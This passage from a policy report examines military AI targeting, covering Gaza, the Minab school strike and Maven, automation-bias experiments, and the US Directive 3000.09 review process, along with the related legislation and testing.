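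RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defense institute, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but concludes from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024), which considers Lavender's ratings of suspicion problematic and risky, had to rely on official statements, media reports, interviews and data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake.

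Citing a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the controversial results to how much confidence Israeli commanders required before treating someone as a target. If they are right, human decisions still caused the problem, but earlier in the process. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence gets a longer list with more innocent people on it, however carefully officers then review it.

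### The arithmetic of review

The time needed for review grows in proportion to the number of recommendations:

| Recommendations per day | At 20 seconds each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5 hours 33 minutes | 167 hours |

The number of wrong targets that people approve is the number of recommendations, multiplied by the error rate, multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. If 10% of 100 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half of those ten errors, they approve five wrong targets.

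If faster software raises the list to 1,000 targets with the same error rate, the list will contain 100 errors, and reviewers must catch 95% of them to keep the number of wrong approvals at five. An armed force that uses software to find more targets therefore needs much better reviewers to keep the number of mistakes constant, unless the software is also more accurate than the process it replaced.

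Spending ten minutes on each target would take slightly more than two people on eight-hour shifts for 100 recommendations, and 21 people for 1,000. A military that can launch a thousand strikes in a day could find 21 analysts. But if a proper check takes three hours, because somebody has to order new satellite images or consult a specialist on the area, the same 1,000 targets would need 375 people.

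More time helps only if the reviewer looks at something that could reveal the error. If an officer checks only whether the target is male, as +972's source described, the check cannot reveal that the software has wrongly linked a man to a militant group. Spending ten minutes with the same outdated database would not correct that error either.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Other counts put the total above 170. The US government first tried to blame Iran, but analysts identified the missile fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not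 have. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which a US official confirmed that the initial inquiry pointed to the US military.

The most detailed account of the causes comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg article that cites anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The inquiry's report remains secret, so outsiders cannot check the account against it.

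The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that by 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update that database, which still listed it as a military site when the war began.

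Maven helped speed up the work on this faulty record. Preparing a list of proposed targets could take hours in earlier wars, but with Maven much of this work took minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some personnel at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The company also said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

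The officials described several other causes. The order for an overwhelming assault left less time to complete the target list. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map civilian surroundings and look for less harmful ways to strike, and no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack the Minab school. The statement in War on the Rocks that an algorithm reportedly picked the target goes further than the later reporting supports. It is unclear whether Maven ranked the school or merely displayed a site already in the database, and whether Claude had any part in it. There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

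In March, former military officials gave Semafor a simpler explanation. They blamed humans, pointing to stale data that people had curated. Military experts said in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison of old and new satellite images, which would have shown the walls and the separate entrance. Bloomberg's account is compatible with this, since the software may have worked as designed while people relied on it for a check it did not do.

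In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a second strike. Its report is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed it. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, an analysis from the Asser Institute, a Dutch center for international law, argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. Under that argument, relying on software would not excuse a failure to verify a target.

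Pentagon officials planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Some officials said the work had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. A provision in the House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. By early December, the Pentagon had apparently still not released it.

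### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The reported failure at Minab looks like the second kind of error, as staff apparently took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound.

Kahn and colleagues tested how readily future officers follow wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source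 as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in 8.3% of trials (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets did so even though they knew that they were doing an exercise and that the machine might be wrong.

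The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which suggests that people distrust algorithms more often than they trust them blindly. This figure is probably misleading. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. The researchers count 516, so they seem to include trials in which the advice confirmed an answer the cadet had already got right, and keeping that answer is not a rejection of the advice.

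The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description was unrelated to whether a particular recommendation was correct. An armed force that tells its officers a program has passed its tests may therefore make them less likely to notice when it is wrong.

These percentages may not apply to a headquarters at war. The cadets outperformed the civilians even in the practice rounds, with 77% correct against 52%, so skill as well as training in AI may explain part of the difference, although the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. The participants had not worked through the night, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. They could also see the aircraft, whereas an officer approving a building as a target may have only a database description.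 The experiment could not measure what happens when a machine flags nothing, so it did not test the error reported at Minab.

Better software will not necessarily solve the problem. A 2016 review of research by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Training officers to distrust machines has its own dangers. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

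### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon has begun to plan for a smaller human role. In April 2026 it approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. It did not announce the new version, which is unclassified, and the public can read only the 2018 version. Bloomberg reviewed the new text and described it in a June article that NDTV republished.

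A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". More cautious passages warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, say commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, and call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the doctrine does not supply.

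A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official described present practice and the chapter concerns the future. But the official did not say which decisions are critical, so the department could give the same reply if people approved every strike but no longer decided which sites the software should propose.

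Monitoring also changes the effect of a staff shortage. An officer who works eight hours and spends ten minutes on each target can review 48 of 100 recommendations. The other 52 wait if each strike needs approval, but if the software acts unless somebody stops it, they go ahead without human review or control.

On the day Bloomberg published its report, the Pentagon announced AI-enabled tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described them as an "interoperable network of AI agents" that would keep human judgment at the center of every targeting decision. An AI agent is a program that carries out several steps towards a goal by itself. One agent could search for intelligence, another rank targets and a third match them with weapons before an officer saw the finished plan. In his statement, Stanley did not specify which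 of these steps would need a person's approval.

Speed is the main military argument for this software, but it can be a poor measure of success. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Thousands of strikes had not won the war in Iran. But several targeting experts hope that more AI will reduce errors, for instance by comparing each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Software that looks for reasons to cancel a strike adds a second check, provided that officers still check targets themselves.

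### The proposal to treat the whole chain as a weapon

*Defining Autonomy*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that if software will soon initiate attacks, a definition of autonomous weapons that covers only drones and missiles may miss the part that matters. The paper calls for the Directive 3000.09 update that NSPM-11 ordered to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one".

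Their first argument is that the directive already defines autonomy by what the human does, not by what the system is made of. A program that assigns targets and orders drones to attack them would fit that definition, even though it runs only on a server. They also point out that NSPM-11 requires people to be able to monitor and correct AI systems themselves, including those that only direct munitions.

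Bondar and Mande draw their practical evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. A single small attack drone can occupy three to six people, so neither army can keep adding drones without software to coordinate them. Ukraine uses a program called Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites and civilians and shares them across its forces. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to make decisions all the way from detecting a target to choosing the weapon. They want the United States to field such software faster, with systematic evaluation of how it behaves and where it fails, and they do not intend their wider definition to slow this down.

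The main difficulty is the scope of the proposed definition. Read narrowly, the definition would not have covered Maven at Minab if, as the Pentagon maintains, people made the final decision to attack. Elsewhere in the paper, CSIS would include any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would cover Maven, but perhaps also programs that schedule refueling aircraft or sort satellite images. Senior officials who had to review all of these would have little time left for the dangerous ones.

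A weapon review might also miss the cause of a mistaken strike. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. She holds the Pentagon responsible, and the reported facts about Minab largely support her. Testing Maven would not have connected the analyst's note to the targeting database or restored the teams that assess harm to civilians.

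Software also changes much more often than a missile does. Palantir altered Maven within months of the strike. Requiring a full review of every such change could delay improvements that save lives, but exempting updates would let a supplier add new functions without review.

Still, the directive requires that controls show operators what they do and what the system does. If this requirement had covered stand-alone targeting software, it would have addressed a failure at Minab. Some of the staff who prepared the strikes on Iran apparently believed that Maven was checking the intelligence for outdated entries. The Pentagon could apply the requirement to targeting software without classifying the software as a weapon.

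## How the United States reviews and approves autonomous weapons

Any such change would belong in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon has already been ordered to update. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump gave the department 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to issue a new version. By early December the Pentagon had not announced an update and no reliable report of one had appeared, so the January 2023 text is still the last published version.

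The Pentagon could have changed the directive without telling the public. *Congressional Notification of Changes to Department of Defense Policy on Autonomy* requires the Pentagon to report a change within 30 days, but only to the congressional defense committees. NSPM-11 also orders a classified annex on sensitive national security issues.

### What NSPM-11 orders

NSPM-11 sets AI policy for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration, and its four goals are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, adapt commercial products, make sure their AI is reliable and controllable, and hold commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. Other clauses cover common testing methods and suppliers' power over the software they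 sell.

Only one sentence of the memorandum concerns Directive 3000.09. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit the four goals, and the Pentagon must review it every year. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published the week of the deadline, described this as an order to adopt AI faster while preserving the chain of command.

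Under these instructions, officials could loosen the directive by abolishing parts of the approval procedure as unnecessary barriers, or tighten it by extending the procedure to make weapons more controllable. NSPM-11 calls a system controllable if people can monitor how it works and what results it produces, and can correct it when necessary. A weapon would meet this definition if an officer could watch it and switch it off, and perhaps also if an engineer could correct its software after a mistaken strike. The memorandum does not use the directive's central phrase, "human judgment".

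Some members of Congress fear that the directive will be loosened. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June what the department was considering. Gallego told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, whose job under Joe Biden included updating the directive, was less worried because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

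The published text of Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and its approval procedure exists for weapons without one. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

### Which weapons need senior review

The 2023 directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but only some of them need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials. A service that wants to develop, field or modify such a weapon has to answer five questions:

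1. Has a senior review already approved this weapon, or one that does not differ substantially from it?
2. Will US forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
3. Does it defend a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, or a base with people on it, against a sudden or massed attack, while an operator supervises it and it fires only at equipment?
4. Does it defend drones or uncrewed vessels on operations, again with an operator supervising and only equipment as targets?
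5. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example a microwave beam that stalls an engine?

If the answer to any question is yes, the weapon does not need senior review. It still goes through ordinary purchasing procedures, testing and legal review.

The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment. An automatic gun that protects a base by shooting down drones is therefore exempt if an operator supervises it, but the same gun needs senior review if it selects attackers on foot as targets.

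The directive excludes programs that attack computer networks. When the department published the current text, Horowitz explained that other policies already governed such programs (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

The service answers the questions itself. It may ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of Pentagon officials that also supports the senior reviewers, for advice. If the service concludes that a weapon is exempt, purchasing rules should require it to record that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. But the US Department of Defense directive does not require the senior reviewers to confirm the conclusion. If a service classifies a drone as semi-autonomous even though its software could select targets on its own, they may never review it.

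### Approval before development and before fielding

A weapon that needs senior review normally goes through it twice. The development review comes before formal development, the stage in which the department commits to a design and pays to engineer it. The fielding review comes before units receive the weapon for operational use.

Three officials must approve a weapon at each of two reviews, one for development and one for fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the development review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the fielding review. The directive does not provide for a majority vote, so one refusal should be enough to stop a weapon.

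The officials must verify a list of points each time:

| Subject | Development review | Fielding review |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and the training let them exercise it and obey the law |
| Time and area of an attack | The design keeps to the commander's intentions, or else the weapon stops or asks for input | No separate item |
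| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimizes both | Protections are in place, and somebody monitors changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
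| Training and controls | No separate item | Operators have adequate training and controls they can understand |
| Use of AI | Plans follow the department's AI principles | Actual use will follow them |
| Legality | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The development review therefore examines mostly designs and plans, while the fielding review examines evidence from a weapon that exists. Both come after research and early prototyping, so a service can build an experimental drone that finds its own targets and fly it on a test range without asking the senior officials. The service needs their approval to send the same prototype to a war, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding, regardless of how few copies exist or how the service bought them.

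The directive requires both a development review and a fielding review for a weapon that the department will develop and then field, which suggests that a weapon a company has already developed needs only the fielding review. The checklist for that review has no separate items for time, area or risk to civilians. The directive's general policy still requires the weapon to keep to the commander's intended time and area, and lawyers must still consider the risk to civilians. But the senior officials do not have to verify each of these points separately, even though the points matter most for a weapon that searches for its own targets.

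None of the points on either list has a numerical threshold. The directive requires reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It explicitly does not require the lowest possible risk, since the safest weapon would be one that never fired. The three officials must therefore decide what is acceptable for each weapon. In the invented example of the truck-hunting drone, they would have to decide whether one wrong attack in five missions is acceptable, or only one in fifty.

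A new version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. The service must decide whether to submit the new version, and the word "substantially" gives it a lot of discretion. A software update that lets a drone recognize fuel trucks as well as tanks probably requires new reviews, while one that only makes it better at recognizing the same tank probably does not.

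### Waivers for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-highest civilian, may waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Only the vice chairman and the three under secretaries, who would otherwise take part in the reviews, can request a waiver.

A waiver removes the approvals and the checklists. The rest of the directive still applies, so the weapon must allow appropriate human judgment, and the service must test it and have lawyers review it. However, no group of senior officials checks whether the service has done this properly.

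The directive does not define an urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review once the emergency is over. The waiver matters most for the weapons that raise the greatest concern, such as those that search for targets over a wide area or select people. Supporters can point to soldiers who need protection against a new threat within weeks, but most weapons that provide such protection are already exempt because they shoot down missiles or drones under supervision.

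### The four example systems

For the ship's gun, the remotely piloted drone, the link-loss drone and the targeting software, the procedure gives the following results:

| System | Is senior review necessary? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic defense gun | No, because it defends a crewed ship under supervision | Removing the supervision, or adding a mode that selects people |
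| Remotely piloted drone | No, because the pilot selects the target | Adding software that is meant to select targets itself |
| Link-loss drone | No, if it may attack only the target its operator marked | Adding a mode in which it looks for another target |
| Targeting software | No, because by itself it is not a weapon system | Connecting it to weapons that attack without a person's approval |

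None of the four needs senior review in its basic form, although three are weapons that can kill people and the fourth may propose thousands of strikes. The procedure focuses on a narrow class of weapons and leaves the rest to ordinary controls.

A small change can bring a weapon into that class. Suppose the Army wants its link-loss drone to search for another tank of the same model if it cannot find the one its operator marked. The drone would then have an autonomous mode, and it would not be exempt even if it kept its semi-autonomous mode.

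The Army would first submit the design to the development review. It would have to show how far and how long the drone will search, and how its plan for using the drone accounts for civilian vehicles. After testing the drone and training its operators, the Army would submit the results to the fielding review. If the Army later wanted the drone to attack trucks too, it would probably have to start again.

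If the Army instead bought a drone that already had the search function and ordered its crews never to use it, the Army could argue that the drone needed no review, because the exemption depends on intended use.

### The criticism that the process is too weak

Human Rights Watch has criticized the directive for allowing waivers and for using vague terms. The text gives these objections some support, since it relies on terms such as "appropriate" judgment, "urgent" need, "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, and "adequate" training. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government defended "appropriate" as a "flexible term" because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation.

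The directive contains no minimum requirements for any type of weapon, although the department could have set them for each type. The need for flexibility is a reasonable argument only against a single definition. A sailor guarding a ship against missiles and a commander sending drones into a town need different rules, and a definition that covered both would be too vague to give much guidance.

Officials reply that the directive was never a ban. In January 2023 Horowitz told the trade publication Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that the new version was "not a major policy change". The rewrite expanded the text from 15 pages to 24. Experts and advocates later told Breaking Defense that it made the procedure clearer by adding a flow chart and the new working group, but did not impose major new limits on autonomous weapons.

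This reply corrects a common misunderstanding but does not answer the objection about vague terms. A review can restrain a military without banning anything if it sometimes rejects weapons or requires changes to them, but outsiders cannot tell whether the U.S. review does. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had any.

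A survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives some evidence about the preparation that such reviews depend on. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anybody would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

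The fielding review covers both points. But the survey looked at ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and some were surveillance or decision-support tools rather than weapons. The survey suggests that project teams may reach the review badly prepared, but it cannot show that the senior officials approved a weapon that failed their own tests.

They may also find little help, because the Pentagon division that teaches the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The GAO found that the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

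### What Congress learns about approvals and waivers

Congress has responded to the secrecy mainly by requiring the Pentagon to report to it. Under *10 USC 130g* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long the department expects it to last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

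The requirement makes it harder to use waivers routinely, because someone has to justify each one in writing. But it does not give Congress a veto, and a weapon could be used before the committees hear of it. The law also does not require the committees to tell the public.

The provision also applies to any directive that replaces the current one. But if a new version dropped the senior review, there would be no waivers to report, and Congress would have to rely on the separate duty to report changes to the directive itself.

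An annual report fills some of the gaps. The U.S. Congress required it in an earlier law, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved and those that received waivers, with the date of each decision. The committees can use these lists to work out how often the department bypasses its own procedure. The lists omit weapons that a service classified as exempt without asking the senior officials, so they would not show whether services classify too many weapons as semi-autonomous.

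### The defense bills for 2027

The annual defense bill now before Congress could turn much of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June 2026. The text on autonomy largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text.

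*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee wants the military to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but also wants to write the existing review process into law. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the process by reissuing its directive.

The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds technical requirements. A weapon must let human operators supervise it and intervene or end an attack, and it must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It must also give its controllers adequate data and record how it selected targets. NOTUS noted that the bill still does not explain what counts as human judgment. An operator could have a working stop button and all the data but only two seconds to decide whether to stop an attack.

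The supervision requirement could prove more restrictive than the committee intends. A drone that selects targets after jamming has cut its radio link cannot receive an order to stop. If the final law required a way to intervene throughout the attack, the drone would violate it, even though the 2023 directive allows such a weapon after senior review. If a timer or a boundary counted as a fail-safe, the drone might comply. The effect would depend heavily on how the Pentagon interpreted a few technical terms.

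Other parts of the Senate version go beyond the directive:

- The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Reviewers could use it to compare a new weapon with similar ones that had gone wrong.
- The military could not use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. Unlike the directive, this would reach stand-alone targeting software.
- AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Current law only states a policy on this. The committee did not include a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

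The committee assigns much of the checking to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation. Liang points out that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the law requires the office to test more weapons with far less money, the tests might be delayed or superficial.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it gives fewer details and would not write the resulting rules into law. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

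The choice between the versions depends partly on how quickly rules should change. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on military AI can be out of date within six months. This is a reason not to put technical details in a statute, which only Congress can amend. Horowitz designed the current directive to adapt to new technology, but he thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans have a central role in decisions on force. The two views are compatible if the law protects the senior review and its main principles while the department keeps the technical standards up to date.

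Neither version had become law by early December. The full Senate never passed its committee's bill, because Democrats objected to the level of spending and the conflict with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that staff from both chambers have been working on a compromise since September. It says a bill is likely to become law eventually, but did not expect a vote before December. Negotiations were still going on when Huber (2026) published *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* in late November.

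The present Congress has only until January to pass a bill. If it does not, the next Congress, with both chambers under Democratic control after the midterm elections, will have to start again. For now, the existing reporting laws apply, but the senior review is required only by a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

### The portfolio manager and the Autonomous Warfare Command

While the update is overdue, the Pentagon has been reorganizing how it buys and uses autonomous weapons. Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's leadership, as Williams (2026) described in *Under new management* in early July. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command would supply autonomous and robotic systems to the whole military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to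 expand AI and drone capabilities*.

The portfolio manager's office is already preparing the command through Project Agincourt. Its head, Owen West, is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office recommends how to divide money among programs, coordinates the services' plans and is developing a faster way to buy weapons. The services will still hold most of the money and run most of the purchases.

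The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. Vincent (2026) obtained a Pentagon memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations, and reported its contents in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

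Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon needs a new law to create a combatant command. Vincent writes that it does, while the National Law Review argues that the president can create one under an existing statute and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the independent budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require new legislation. The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. It would also let the command conduct operational tests, so the organization responsible for spreading autonomous weapons through the military would help judge whether they work.

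Neither the portfolio manager nor the future commander has a formal role in the senior review under the published directive. The same under secretaries and the vice chairman must still approve a weapon, and the directive applies to every part of the department, including any new command. The two positions do change who decides which weapons reach the review, because an office that steers investment can determine whether a dozen designs for target-hunting drones are ready for it or none are.

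The directive would also need a small amendment if the Autonomous Warfare Command gained the power to buy weapons. It makes the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, responsible for submitting weapons to the senior officials. Other combatant commands are only required to use weapons within the terms of their approval. Unless the directive names the Autonomous Warfare Command among those that must submit weapons, it may be unclear who has to start a review.

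The new buying method could put more pressure on the review. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, West and his deputy wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in quantity. Using even a handful of prototypes in combat requires a fielding review, though using them in exercises does not. If the department used combat to test whether an autonomous weapon works, the officials would have to approve it before they had the evidence the new method is supposed to produce. They could insist on realistic tests first, or the deputy secretary could grant a waiver.

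Hegseth has already shortened other reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes a memo he signed on 28 September, which gives lawyers ten days to review such a weapon once they have the necessary information. The memo also stops the military services from repeating one another's safety reviews unless something important has changed. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon.

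The military has good reasons to hurry when drones are attacking a base, and repeating an identical safety review adds no protection. The memo does not change the rules for using these weapons. But many of them are exempt from senior review because they operate under supervision, defend people, and fire only at equipment. For those weapons, the safety and legal reviews that Hegseth has shortened are among the few checks left before troops receive them.

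## Testing and legal review before a weapon is used

Every US autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through testing and legal review, including those that need no approval from senior officials. Testers find out how often the weapon fails and in what conditions. Lawyers decide whether forces can use it lawfully. For a weapon that picks its own targets, that decision depends heavily on the test results.

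### From the laboratory to service

Testing usually begins in a laboratory, where engineers run the software on images they did not use to train it and count its mistakes. Software for a truck-hunting drone, for example, would have to sort thousands of pictures of military trucks, delivery vans and buses. The engineers then test the software in simulated missions, and later install it in a real drone and fly it over a test range. These stages are called developmental testing, and the engineers can still change the design during them.

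In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions that resemble combat, while other troops play the enemy. Once the weapon is in service, the armed force has to keep monitoring it and test any changes.

The US Department of Defense directive requires both kinds of testing no matter how a service buys the weapon. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, keeps its attacks within the intended time and area, and is robust enough to make failures rare and limit their consequences. Testers must also look for behavior that nobody anticipated. For example, two drones that work well alone might both abandon a target because each treats the other as an obstacle.

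The directive defines failure broadly, including software errors, jamming, decoys, human error and poor interaction between people and machines. If a trained operator misreads the screen and attacks the wrong truck, the weapon has failed the trial even if its software worked as designed. Both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 would count as failures under this definition.

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

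Britain's JSP 936 applies to military AI in general, so a team that builds targeting software has to produce evidence about the software even if it is not part of a weapon. It covers quality, safety and security throughout a system's life. It also requires forces to stop using a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, so the team has to define those bounds beforehand and someone has to measure the system's behavior in service.

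There is little public evidence on how well British teams test and legally review weapons before use. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assesses the ministry's progress in adopting responsible AI practices, so it cannot show whether a particular weapon works.

### Why AI is harder to test

Engineers can test a mechanical fuze at the extremes of temperature and shock expected in use. If it works at both extremes, they have good reason to expect it to work in between, because they understand the forces involved. They cannot draw the same conclusion about software trained to recognize trucks in images. It may work in bright sun and in heavy rain but fail on a snowy road at dusk, and the engineers may not know which features of the image it relies on.

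In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which US Marines tried to approach a robot trained to detect people. Two Marines somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. Engineers had trained it on Marines who walked normally.

The Marines didn't need to know how the software worked to defeat it. An enemy who captures a drone can experiment with it for weeks, and any trick that fools it will probably fool every other drone with the same software. Testers can include decoys, camouflage and jamming in their trials, as the directive requires, but only the kinds they think of.

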